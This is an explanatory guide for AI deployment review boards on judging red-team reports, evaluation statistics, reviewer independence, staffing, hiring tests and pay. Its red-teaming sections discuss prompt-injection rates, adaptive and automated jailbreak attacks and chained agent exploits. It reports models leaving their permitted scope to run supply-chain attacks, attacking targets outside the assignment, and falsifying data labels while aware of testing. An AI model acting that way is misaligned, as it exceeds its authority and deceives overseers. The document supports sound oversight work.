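Two results for GPT-6 Astra show how much depends on the number of tries. Both concern indirect prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that a model will read, as the vendor's testers did with the letters. In OpenAI's internal tests, the model resisted 99.79% of attempts. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, reported an 8.5% chance of at least one success within 15 attempts, averaged over its scenarios. Fifteen independent attempts at OpenAI's failure rate of 0.21% would give only about 3%, so the rest of the gap must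 come from other differences between the tests. A dossier could report either 0.21% or 8.5% as the attack success rate.

Gray Swan's average also shows why the assumption of equal and independent attempts matters. If each scenario had a 0.6% chance of failing on every attempt, about 8.5% of scenarios would fail within 15 attempts and about 45% within 100. But the average would also be 8.5% if a few scenarios failed every time and the others never did, and then further attempts would change nothing. The board needs the results for each scenario to distinguish these cases.

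Real attackers make the formulas even less reliable, because they learn. A failed attempt can show what to change, so the hundredth may have a far better chance than the first. Once someone publishes a working method, others can succeed on their first try. The 3/*n* bound applies only to people who attack the way the testers did, and if the 60 attempts were 60 rewordings of one idea, it is too optimistic even for them. OpenAI partly addresses this by using automated attackers that adjust to the model's answers and counting the model as safe only if it withstands every attempt the attacker is allowed. A reviewer can ask an applicant for results in that form.

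The figures can also overstate the risk in ordinary use, since testers choose difficult cases. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol some of the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and planted an easier target outside the assignment. At maximum reasoning effort, the model mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of cases. When OpenAI simulated the same model's work on 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 0.135% of them. A board can't use the first figure to predict ordinary use, and the second is little reason for confidence about how the model would behave if a user gave it an impossible hacking task.

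### Results from one configuration do not carry over to another

In September 2026, AISI reported on its tests of a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in simulated security exercises. It recorded how often the model left the permitted scope and completed a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people use. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that this happened in 29.2% of runs with Astra, 6.3% with GPT-5.6 Sol and none with GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, separate programs designed to block this kind of activity.

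A company that wants to use the released Astra for customer service can't infer that it will attack somebody's software in 29% of conversations, because the product has its classifiers on and its instructions, tools and tasks differ from those in the test. But the result is evidence that the model's training alone does not reliably prevent the behaviour, at least in simulation, so safety depends more on the classifiers and other controls. The board should therefore ask for tests of the complete system with the classifiers on, and find out what happens when the classifiers fail.

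The wording of the instructions alone had a large effect. OpenAI's card reports that Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) of AISI's evaluation when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. AISI's later account gives a rate of 29.2%, presumably because it covers different runs or counts them differently, so a dossier that quotes either figure should identify the runs behind it. Unclear instructions may also have contributed to the AISI test reaching real targets. According to OpenAI's account, nobody had explicitly told the agents in that test how they could and could not use the open internet.

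Two tests can even rank the same models differently. Astra attacked more often than GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's simulations, but made no attacks in OpenAI's test with the planted target. Neither test used the production cyber safeguards. A vendor could honestly cite OpenAI's test to show that Astra, the newer model, is safer, and a critic could cite AISI's to show the opposite. OpenAI cautions that its finding of no attacks covers two planted services in unusually hard challenges and is limited evidence about other tasks.

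Customers of the same model may get different safeguards. OpenAI runs a programme called Daybreak that gives vetted security teams more freedom to do defensive work. On a set of tasks that required writing code to prove that a software flaw is exploitable, Astra completed 2.4% under the standard safeguards and 92% under the programme's Daybreak Blue setting. A company in the programme would learn very little about its own exposure from a red-team report on the standard product.

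Developers make the same point when a result is unwelcome. After the AISI incident, an OpenAI spokesperson told Scientific American that the tests were run under "conditions that do not reflect ordinary use". According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, when GPT-6.2 Astra beat the Zero Energy network in December, the company replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public one had tighter safeguards. These objections are fair, and a board should raise them as readily against results that favour the applicant. The simplest way is to write out the tested and proposed configurations side by side, including the model version, instructions, tools, internet access, classifiers and users, and ask for a rerun wherever a difference could affect the harm in question.

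### What people, programs and specialists each miss

Human testers can notice and follow up odd behaviour that nobody told them to look for, but they are too slow to find rare failures. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, ran Astra 10,000 times on a simulated research task and found that the model had falsified data labels in 17 runs, or 0.17%. Somebody who ran the task 100 times would have had only about a 16% chance of seeing this at all. Even with so many runs, Apollo regards the low rates as weak evidence either way, because it had just three days and the model often mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested.

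Automated red-teaming, in which one model attacks another, allows testers to try a large number of attacks. For Astra, one part of OpenAI's automated work used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, not counting the computing for the attacking models. OpenAI's automated searches found new jailbreaks, and the company added protections against them, while the four private organisations reported none that met OpenAI's criteria. This doesn't prove that programs are better than human testers, because OpenAI's attackers could see the model's written reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, and the private testers used automated tools as well as people.

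An automated attacker can detect only the successes that its scoring rule describes. If a developer also trained its model against that attacker, good results may show only that the model has learned to resist it. OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed set of jailbreak tests from an attacker that had not supplied any training data. A reviewer should ask for separate results on that half. New attack techniques are another reason for caution. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems.

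Domain experts are better at judging what a weakness could lead to. In 2025 a team at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the team at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker. If the team had stopped there, it would have reported the flaws as harmless. But its members knew both conventional security and AI agents, and on further analysis they combined the flaws with a weakness in the agent itself to create an attack that worked about half the time.

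Experts can also tell whether an answer that got past the safeguards was useful. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that Astra's safeguarded version refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse. In its assessment of the previous model, SecureBio had noted that answers that are not refusals vary in risk, and it takes a biologist to sort them. But experts tend to look for the dangers of their own field, so a biologist may not think to check whether the system leaks customer records.

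These cases suggest that a board should look at who did the testing before it looks at the success rate, though the comparison is not controlled because the teams had different targets, access and time. For the triage assistant, a program could try thousands of variations on a misleading note, a security tester could examine the letters, and a triage nurse could write realistic notes and judge which errors would hurt someone.

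### A marked-up report on the triage assistant

A reviewer's notes are easier to use if they separate what the vendor tested from what it only claims. In *From Battlefield to Boardroom*, Janssen (2026) proposes grading the assumptions behind a company's AI strategy as documented, tested, inferred, asserted, contradicted or unknown. Withheld evidence counts as unknown, and Janssen treats that as a finding in its own right. The scale has not been empirically validated and its grades are not probabilities, but it suits a red-team report well enough.

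Here is the vendor's summary, which is invented like the hospital, with a reviewer's notes.

| Vendor's summary | Reviewer's notes |
|---|---|
| "We tested version 2.3 of the assistant in March." | We would be installing 2.5, which runs on a newer model. Please list the changes and repeat the test on 2.5. Until then, *unknown*. |
| "Four of our security engineers carried out the work over two weeks." | Is that 20 hours or 300? How were they split between the three harms? No triage nurse took part. |
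| "They used the nurse's screen, with all safeguards on." | This matches our intended use. But the fixed low-oxygen rule may have corrected some of the model's mistakes, so please also give its proposals before the rule applied. *Tested*, for version 2.3. |
| "An attempt succeeded if it lowered the urgency by at least two levels or revealed another patient's details." | One level too low can delay treatment for a heart attack. Please rescore the logs with a one-level rule. What about patients who exaggerate to jump the queue? |
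| "Only 12 of 400 attempts succeeded (3%)." | The appendix has 9 successes in 40 attempts with letters, which is 22.5%. The 3% is low mainly because three quarters of the attempts used notes. |
| "Patient data is secure." | There were no successes in 60 attempts, so the true rate could be as high as 5%, and higher for someone who adapts. *Inferred*. |
| "All 12 successes were of low severity, because a nurse confirms each proposal." | Did anyone test whether busy nurses catch these errors? Rate the severity as if the nurse accepts the proposal. *Asserted*. |
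| "We have fixed the problem with referral letters." | There is no retest. Someone who did not write the fix should repeat the nine successes, try new ones and check that ordinary letters still work. *Asserted*. |
| "The assistant is robust against manipulation." | *Contradicted* by the letters. |

The reviewer doesn't need all of these answers before advising the committee. The letters come first, because that attack worked most often and the fix is untested. The eight-week silent trial that the committee has already ordered won't help much, since nobody may send a manipulated letter in that time. If the vendor retests with 40 new letters and none succeeds, the upper bound on the attack's success rate is still about 7.5%. The committee could ask for 300 letters instead. If nurses can do without the feature, it could also have the vendor stop the assistant from reading letters, which closes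 that route without further testing.

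## Deciding which skills the board needs and where to get them

Few people have all the kinds of knowledge needed to check a harness and a red-team report. A board can list the checks it expects to make and ask who could carry out each one. Most boards need four specialists and a chair.

An evaluation engineer, who has built and run test harnesses, reads the configuration file, samples the transcripts and reruns part of the test. A statistician works out the margins of error and judges claims that a difference was "not significant". A security tester can tell how hard a red team tried and how varied its attempts were. A specialist in the field of use, such as a triage nurse in the hospital's case, knows whether the test cases resemble real work and which mistakes would injure someone.

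The chair doesn't need to be able to do any of these jobs, but has to question all four specialists and notice when their answers conflict. If the engineer says the score is sound and the nurse says the cases look nothing like the ones that come in on a Saturday night, the chair has to find out whether the committee can still use the score.

One person can often be both evaluation engineer and statistician, because routine evaluation work involves the simpler statistics. The board can then call in a statistician for a randomised trial or a complicated grouping of tasks. Some evaluation engineers can also test a chatbot's defences, though fewer could test a hospital network's. The field specialist is the hardest to combine with another role, since the board needs a nurse for triage, a pharmacist for prescribing and a recruiter for a hiring tool. The chair should not also be the main technical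 reviewer, because nobody would then be in a position to question the review.

### Effective challenge

Banks have dealt with a similar problem for years. They use statistical models to approve loans and estimate losses, and the people who make decisions from the results often have a different background from the people who build the models. In 2011, two US bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), told banks to subject their models to "effective challenge". Their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually known as SR 11-7, defines this as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes. Effective challenge depends on these people's incentives, competence and influence.

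On April 17, 2026, the two supervisors and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance with a shorter text, SR 26-2. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the challengers need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to effect change. The main difference is that independence has replaced incentives. The older wording is more useful to a review board because the supervisors treated independence as only one way to get the incentives right, along with pay, performance reviews and a culture that welcomes questions. A reviewer in a separate department who earns a bonus for every launch is formally independent but still has a financial reason to approve launches.

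Neither version binds an AI review board, and the new one hardly binds banks, since supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. The new version also leaves out generative AI and agentic AI, meaning systems that take actions by themselves. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that this leaves bankers to work out much of the problem themselves. In November 2026 the OCC partly filled the gap with a framework for its examiners. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* points out that the framework imposes no new requirements.

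According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), examiners may also consider whether the people overseeing an AI system have enough information, as well as the authority and practical ability to intervene. PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026), which relies on a law firm's analysis, reports the OCC's warning that a person who just clicks "approve" is not providing real oversight. These passages concern staff who supervise a system in use, but a committee member voting on a dossier is in much the same position, because they can't challenge an incident they have never heard about.

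For an AI review board, the three conditions of 2011 come to something like this.

**Incentives.** The hospital's digital services team should not review its own application. The emergency department has a less obvious conflict of interest, since its manager may want the assistant to shorten the queue. The Federal Reserve and OCC warned that users of a model tend to focus on whatever affects their own results and are less likely to challenge an outcome that benefits them. The committee should still ask the department's nurses for criticism, but it also needs a clinical reviewer from outside the department. The applicant can do much of the testing itself if an independent person examines the work critically and carries out additional checks, such as a partial rerun.

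For competence, the bank supervisors asked for both technical skill and familiarity with the business and the model's intended use. An excellent engineer who has never seen a triage desk has only part of that. The supervisors also accepted that a smaller bank that buys its models may not need its own model developers. By the same reasoning, a hospital needs people who can judge a test of a language model, even if they couldn't build the model themselves.

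**Influence.** Reviewers need explicit authority to challenge the applicant and escalate their findings, and they should report to somebody senior enough to get problems fixed. The supervisors suggested looking for cases in which a review had changed a model or its use. A board can list its last ten reviews, with the reviewers' objections and what the applicant changed in response. If nothing changed in any of them, it is more likely that the reviewers found too little or were ignored than that every proposal was excellent. The two delays that OpenAI's safety committee formally requested are some evidence of its influence.

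### Should the expert have a vote?

A board can meet these conditions without making an expert a voting member, and some lawyers think it usually should. Gesser, Juergens and Regner, partners at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, point out in *Board Oversight of AI* (2026) that few people combine deep knowledge of AI with the qualifications to direct a public company. The other directors may also defer to a designated expert, which reduces debate and gives them less reason to learn about AI themselves. Experts also tend to come from the technology industry, and may own shares in AI companies or have dealings with vendors.

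Instead, the lawyers suggest that directors rely on managers and outside advisers. Delaware's corporation law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on officers, employees and carefully selected experts for matters within those people's competence. The lawyers still want every director to have basic AI literacy, and they say these difficulties should not stop a company from appointing a suitable expert it has found.

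A board without an expert member also defers to others, usually to management. On a review board, management is often the applicant or has already backed the application. The legal protection limits directors' liability but doesn't correct a faulty evaluation. An outside adviser may also wait for questions, which would not have helped the hospital's committee because it never asked how the vendor had tuned its prompts. A voting member can raise the subject without being asked, press for an answer and refuse to approve without one.

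EqualAI's *AI Governance Playbook for Boards* recommends that companies consider electing directors with AI expertise. It cites a Deloitte survey in which 40% of boards were reconsidering their composition because of AI. Directors seem divided. In a survey by the US National Association of Corporate Directors, 26% named director education and expertise as the most critical factor in overseeing AI, and 25% chose a management team with the right focus and expertise.

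Both sides have something to sell, since Debevoise advises boards and EqualAI, a nonprofit, runs a certification programme for executives. Neither offers evidence that having an expert makes a board's decisions better or worse. But they disagree less than it seems, because the Debevoise lawyers argue that AI is fundamental enough to require an expert director at only a very small percentage of companies, and a company that develops advanced models is surely one of them. Its safety committee should probably have at least two experts, as OpenAI's now does, because the other members can learn a lot from hearing them disagree.

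For most deployment committees, the better choice is a technical secretariat, a small staff (perhaps one person) that works for the committee and reports to its chair. The secretariat obtains the files, checks the dossier or finds someone who can, and writes a short note on what the evidence supports and what is missing. It should be able to put an item on the agenda without waiting for a member to ask.

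The members still need some training, or they will defer to the secretariat as they might have deferred to an expert director. EqualAI's playbook reports that only 18% of directors surveyed had an established AI education plan. Half a day working through an old dossier would be a start. By the end, each member should be able to ask how many cases a percentage is based on, which version the applicant tested and what the applicant counted as a success. The chair can also reduce deference by having members write down their main doubt before the specialist speaks.

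### How much work is there?

Suppose the hospital's committee expects forty proposals a year. It expects thirty to be low-risk and allows 4 hours for each, enough to read a short dossier and check the arithmetic. Eight medium-risk proposals take 30 hours each, and two high-risk ones, including the triage assistant, take 200 hours each. The total is 30 × 4 + 8 × 30 + 2 × 200 = 760 hours. If a full-time employee has about 1,500 hours a year for reviews, after holidays, meetings and other duties, the committee needs roughly half a full-time post.

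Advertising a half-time job on that basis would be a mistake. The table divides the same hours among the roles, using invented but plausible proportions.

| Role | 30 low-risk | 8 medium-risk | 2 high-risk | Total hours | Share of a post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation engineer | 90 | 96 | 160 | 346 | 23% |
| Statistician | 0 | 32 | 40 | 72 | 5% |
| Security tester | 0 | 48 | 120 | 168 | 11% |
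| Field specialist | 30 | 48 | 60 | 138 | 9% |
| Chair | 0 | 16 | 20 | 36 | 2% |
| **Total** | **120** | **240** | **400** | **760** | **51%** |

No role has enough work to fill even a quarter of a post. The two high-risk cases make up more than half of the work and need every speciality, and they may well arrive at the same time. A half-time reviewer has about 14 hours a week, so one 200-hour case would take about 14 weeks, even if the reviewer had all the necessary skills and no other work.

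The total also depends on sorting the proposals correctly. If ten of the thirty low-risk proposals need a medium review, the committee needs another 260 hours. The OCC's framework offers some help. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* describes the framework's four illustrative levels of risk, from tools that people fully control and that handle no sensitive data to partly or fully autonomous systems that greatly affect customers or finances. Examiners may also consider whether anyone can reverse a decision. Technical sophistication matters less, so a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal memos. By the same reasoning, a hospital should probably spend more time reviewing a basic tool that cancels appointments than a sophisticated one that summarises meetings.

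### Hiring, secondment or external review

A board can hire specialists, arrange a secondment (borrowing an employee from another organisation for a fixed term) or commission an external reviewer (someone from outside both the board and the applicant). The entries below are typical, but a particular contract could change most of them.

| | Hiring | Secondment | External review |
|---|---|---|---|
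| Speed | Slow: often months before the first review | Moderate: two employers have to agree terms | Fast if a contract is already in place |
| Cost | A salary all year, however few proposals arrive | Part or all of a salary for a fixed term | A high hourly price, but little between reviews |
| Independence | Free of the vendor, but exposed to pressure from colleagues who want the system | Depends on the home employer and its interests | Free of internal pressure, but the reviewer may want another contract |
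| Access | Good inside the organisation; vendor files only if the purchase contract provides them | Much like an employee's, unless the home employer is a competitor | Whatever the contract allows |
| Knowledge retained | High, until the person leaves | Moderate, if the secondee trains others | Low, apart from the report and any shared code |

The hospital will probably need a mixture of new hires, existing staff and outside contractors. It could hire one evaluation engineer who is good at statistics, whose reviews would take 418 hours a year, or 28% of a post. The engineer could spend the rest of the post on the secretariat's other work, such as chasing missing files, training members and monitoring approved systems, which the 760 hours don't include. The field specialists already work at the hospital, but their departments have to release them for 138 hours a year and find cover. An external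 firm could do the 168 hours of security testing.

Several hospitals could also share a secretariat. Three with the same workload would need 2,280 hours of reviews, or about one and a half posts, and could save some of that time when they review the same product. Sharing would spread good methods, but a mistake by the shared reviewer could mislead all three committees.

A hospital that outsources nearly all its reviews should still keep someone who can define the question and understand the answer. Without that person, it can't check a consultant's report any more than it could check the vendor's. In its 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve advised banks that use external help to oversee it properly and integrate the work into their own risk management.

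### What software and AI models can take over

Ordinary software already does some of this work well. A script can recompute the total from the results table, find missing rows, count attempts that ran out of budget and rerun a test with one setting changed. Someone has to decide what to check and write the script, but the committee can then reuse it on every dossier in the same format.

AI models can do less predictable tasks, such as searching thousands of transcripts for cheating or for signs that a model recognised the test, but they make mistakes. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, AI agents flagged fewer than half as many tasks for lenient tests as human reviewers did. Some of the gap may come from disagreement about each task's main fault, and a single comparison on programming tasks is weak evidence of how well a model would handle a triage dossier.

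A board that uses a model to search transcripts should measure the model's errors. Suppose the model searches a vendor's 400 red-team transcripts and flags 30 as possible successes. A reviewer reads all 30, then a random 60 of the other 370. If those 60 contain no missed successes, the rule of three (3 divided by the number of transcripts sampled) still gives an upper limit of 5% on the miss rate among the unflagged transcripts, or about 18 missed successes. The vendor reported only 12 successes in total, so this check is too weak to confirm that figure. The reviewer can read more transcripts, or plant some with known faults and count how many the model finds.

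The savings are useful but limited. If reading transcripts takes half of the evaluation engineer's 346 hours, and a model halves that time, the hospital saves about 87 hours a year, or 11% of the total. The hospital still needs the nurse to judge which errors matter.

The committee should not use the applicant's own model for this work. The triage assistant runs on a large developer's model, and if that model misreads a note as a mild complaint, it may make the same mistake when it reviews the transcript. Its agreement with the assistant would then be weak evidence that the assistant was right. The developer also trains and updates the model and gains if the hospital approves the product, which is a conflict of interest even if nobody tampers with anything. The Federal Reserve and OCC took a similar view of people in 2011, when they said that a model's developer is an important source of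 information about it but that banks cannot rely on the developer as an objective or sole source.

A model from another company is better than the developer's own, but that company may be a competitor with an interest in the opposite result, and two models trained on similar material can still make the same mistakes. Any reviewing model may also follow instructions hidden in the transcripts it reads, especially when a red-team report is full of them. The secretariat should record the model's version and prompt, and a person should read every transcript that affects the decision.

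A developer's safety committee may have transcripts that are too sensitive to send to another company. It could instead search them with a rival's openly available model, run on its own computers. If that model is too weak, the committee can use the developer's own model to find transcripts worth reading, but people should also read a random sample of the ones it didn't flag.

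## Hiring evaluation specialists

The hypothetical hospital has decided to hire one evaluation engineer who is good at statistics. It has to describe the job, find people who can do it, test them, make an offer before another employer does, and keep whoever accepts.

### Describing the job and finding candidates

The hospital's advertisement can describe the first six months' work: rerunning the triage assistant on 100 fresh visits, checking a sample of transcripts for marking errors, and explaining the results in a one-page note that a nurse can follow. Asking for an "AI expert" is too vague, because many good machine learning engineers have never examined another team's test. The job requires programming, experience running an evaluation harness, knowledge of small-sample statistics, and clear writing. The advertisement should also say that the engineer will report to the committee's chair.

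Candidates can show their skill in several ways. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, asks applicants for one security research post for relevant output, such as software tools, disclosed vulnerabilities, results in hacking competitions, publications or technical reports. It also asks for a record of explaining technical work to non-technical audiences, which a review board needs at least as much as technical skill.

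AISI draws its staff from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. The leader of one of its red teams chose it over a technology job in San Francisco. A hospital will attract fewer such people, but it can recruit clinical trial statisticians, software testers and medical device safety engineers, whose jobs already involve looking for faults. Contributors to Inspect, AISI's free software for building evaluations, have public examples of their work.

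### A test with planted faults

The AI Security Institute gives technical applicants one or two skills assessments, such as a technical interview or a take-home coding test, and two to four interviews, according to its *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. A coding test suits people who will build evaluations, but a review board mostly needs people who can find faults in other people's. Its test should therefore give applicants a flawed evaluation and ask them to identify the problems.

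One hiring exercise takes about three hours, and the hospital should pay candidates for that time. They receive a dossier on an imaginary assistant that sorts patients' messages to a clinic into "urgent" and "routine". The dossier's summary gives a claimed accuracy of 90% on 200 messages, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. The candidates also get the messages, the configuration file, forty lines of grader code, twenty transcripts and the results table. The evaluation harness has five planted faults.

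| Part of the harness | Planted fault | What a good answer explains |
|---|---|---|
| Task set | Some messages include the doctor's reply | The assistant sees information that staff would not have when they sort the message, so the score is probably too high |
| Prompt | Three test messages appear in the prompt as worked examples, with the answers | The assistant can copy the answers; remove these messages and their rewordings, then rescore |
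| Grader | The code looks for the word "urgent", so it reads "not urgent" as urgent | Some right answers lose marks, and some dangerous misses count as correct |
| Total | The script leaves out 20 attempts that timed out | The assistant got 162 right out of 180, or 90%, but 162 out of 200 is only 81% |
| Margin of error | The 200 messages are 40 originals in five versions each, and the summary treats them as independent | The true margin could be more than twice as wide |

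The two-page red-team report describes the harms, the testers' skills, their access, the version they tested, every attempt and the severity of each success. It omits the hours the testers spent, the definition of success and whether anyone retested the fixes.

The dossier also needs a few details that look suspicious but are correct. For example, the team removed ten duplicate messages, but a dated note shows it did so before the first run. The red-team report also gives an upper limit of 1% for the success rate of an attack that failed in all 300 attempts, which follows from the rule of three.

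| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Each planted fault | 1 for finding it, 1 for explaining its effect, 1 for a sensible check or repair |
| Each omission | 1 for noticing it, 1 for explaining what the committee cannot conclude without it |
| A 200-word note to the chair on whether to rely on the 90% | Up to 4 |
| Each false alarm | Minus 1, or minus 2 if the note to the chair repeats it |

The maximum score is 25. A false alarm is a confident claim that something is wrong when it isn't, so asking a question loses no points. A real fault that the designers introduced by accident earns the same points as the ones they planted.

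Suppose one candidate finds all the faults and omissions and writes a mediocre note, for 23 points, but also raises ten false alarms and repeats two of them in the note. The 12-point penalty leaves 11. A second candidate explains four faults and two omissions fully, writes a good note and raises one false alarm, for 12 + 4 + 3 − 1 = 18. Without the penalty, the first candidate would have won by 23 to 19. But if the board hired the first candidate, a chair without technical training could not tell the new specialist's good objections from the bad ones, and the applicant might spend weeks answering both.

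Eight planted items are a small sample, so a difference of two or three points between candidates means little. The hospital should use the test to reject people who miss most of the faults, and choose among the rest by interview. An experienced evaluator should try the test first to catch unintended faults, and two people should mark the answers separately without seeing the candidates' names. If nobody at the hospital can do this, a university department may be willing to build and mark the test for a fee.

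Candidates will use AI models at work, so there is little point in forbidding them here. A half-hour conversation afterwards shows whether candidates understand their own answers. The interviewer might ask what would happen to the score if 20 of the 162 correct answers had depended on the doctor's reply.

### What certificates show

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities and risk assessments. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify organisations against that standard. In *What boards should demand from AI*, Legara welcomes ISO/IEC 42006 as a sign that the auditing profession is formalising its own accountability, but adds that auditors' competence in machine learning, bias and data governance is still uneven.

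Someone who has worked for a certification body should be good at checking whether a vendor has a testing procedure and follows it. That is useful, but the vendor in the job test could follow its procedure and still have a grader that counts "not urgent" as urgent, which only someone who read the code or the transcripts would notice.

The same caution applies to certificates for individuals. A lead auditor certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 shows that someone has been trained to audit a management system. The AI governance certificate from the privacy association IAPP, which Legara holds, and the AI audit certificate from ISACA, an association of information systems auditors, both rely on multiple-choice exams. They are reasonable evidence that someone knows the vocabulary, the main laws and the usual controls, so they may suit a secretariat's administrator or a new chair. The hospital should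 give them little weight compared with the job test when it hires the engineer. A doctorate in machine learning isn't sufficient evidence either, since its holder may never have checked anyone else's evaluation.

### How AISI got permission to hire quickly

British government departments must normally appoint civil servants on merit after a fair and open competition. This was a problem for AISI in 2024, because the researchers it wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains how the Commission, which regulates this recruitment, dealt with the problem.

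The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 lets the Commission exempt appointments from open competition when the needs of the civil service justify it. AISI's parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), argued that the institute had to start work fast to meet an urgent goal, and that the rest of government did not have the skills it needed. Asking for an exemption for each senior candidate would have taken time. The Commission therefore tried out "class approvals", which let a department get approval for several appointments, on agreed conditions, before it knows whom it will appoint.

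AISI's conditions covered the type of role and the method of recruitment, and required both technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission first allowed AISI a small number of appointments and monitored them closely, then raised the number as AISI improved its assessments and reporting. It has since extended the approach to other organisations.

DSIT was already making appointments by exemption regularly. Its *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request reported 13 across the department in July 2024 and 3 in August up to the date of the reply. It said that many recent appointees were technical staff for AISI with skills the civil service lacked.

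The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* lists 15 of the more senior appointments AISI made in 2025, all on temporary terms of 24 months. The appointees include research and software engineers, a head of testing, a head of alignment and a chief information security officer. The list leaves out lower grades, confidential names and people who never took up the job, so it does not show AISI's total recruitment.

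The arrangement seems to have worked, although the evidence comes mainly from the organisations that made it. DSIT (2026) reports that AISI has grown to more than 100 technical staff. *AI unit grows to more than 40 staff after move to DSIT* (Trendall, 2024) reports that another government AI unit, the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, had filled just over 60% of its planned posts ten months after launch. The units had different jobs and budgets, so the comparison can't show how much the class approvals helped. The Commission's account also gives no figure for how long AISI's hires took.

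A hospital or agency can copy the main idea by getting approval for the post and its conditions before it has a candidate. Finance can approve the salary range, and the panel can reserve interview dates, before the advertisement appears. The chair should have authority to make an offer within that range on the day of the final interview, subject to references. Security checks may still delay hiring. AISI can hire almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor visas, but two common levels of vetting usually require at least two years' recent residence in the UK.

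### Pay, staff and budgets

The AI Security Institute (AISI) sets technical pay by adding an allowance to an ordinary civil service salary. The first three columns below come from its *Expression of Interest*, an advertisement from August 2026. The last column is AISI's contribution to the employee's pension, which is 28.97% of the base salary and comes on top of pay.

| Level | Total pay | Base salary | Employer's pension contribution |
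|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | about £11,500 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | about £13,700 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | about £17,900 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | about £21,600 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | about £21,600 |

The allowance makes up almost half of pay at Level 7, and AISI pays no pension contribution on it. *Software Engineer*, an AISI advertisement from 2025, listed the same total pay for Levels 3 to 6 but lower base salaries. The rise in base salaries since then has therefore increased pension contributions but not monthly pay. AISI can pay more for a few leadership posts. The AI Security Institute's *Director AISI* (June 2026) offered up to £162,500 and gives the organisation's size as about 200 staff.

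AISI's annual budget is about £66 million, according to an opinion column in Mint. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the government promised the institute another £120 million in October 2026, but did not give the number of years the money covers.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), gets $10 million a year. That is about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026). *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) describes a request to raise the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal year 2027. Congress was still considering the request in June.

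IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated what the American centre would need to do its job. It assumed a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025, and a full cost of about $350,000 per person, so $10 million would pay for about 28 people, with nothing left for computing. IFP thinks senior researchers would need to be paid more than the ordinary cap, which special federal pay authorities allow. AISI's £145,000 is worth roughly $193,000, so the two governments' normal limits are close, and the difference is mainly in how many people each can afford.

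The EU AI Office, the European Commission unit that supervises general-purpose models, has recruited technical specialists as contract agents. It pays them on the Commission's ordinary scales, which, unlike AISI's, include no technical allowance. The laboratories pay far more than any of these bodies. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI commonly advertised salaries of $300,000 or more for research engineers, plus shares.

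Candidates consider an employer's stability as well as its pay. One director of the American centre lasted only days in April 2026, the next resigned after a few months, and the centre still had no permanent head in November. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported plans to move three more senior officials out of it. AISI has also faced uncertainty because the British government decided in July to disband DSIT. According to Computer Weekly, the peer Lionel Tarassenko warned that such a reorganisation takes 12 months and asked for assurances that AISI could keep up its momentum.

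### If the employer cannot match this pay

A hospital doesn't need someone who can invent new tests for the most advanced models, so it isn't always competing with AISI for staff. Even some research employers offer less than AISI's lowest level. In autumn 2026 the Alan Turing Institute advertised a permanent research engineering post in defence and national security at £57,000 to £62,000. In August, the Alan Turing Institute (2026) advertised a fixed-term post in the same field at £45,505 to £51,241. These advertised salaries don't show how good the applicants were.

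Hospitals that share a post can offer a better salary. The hospital needs 418 hours of engineering and statistics a year, so three similar hospitals need 1,254, which fits within one full-time post of 1,500 hours. A salary of £90,000, within AISI's Level 4 range, would cost each hospital £30,000 plus a third of the pension and other employment costs. One hospital should be the legal employer. The three need a written agreement on whose case goes first when two urgent ones arrive together. Their vendor contracts must allow the engineer to use what she learns about a product at one hospital when she reviews it at another.

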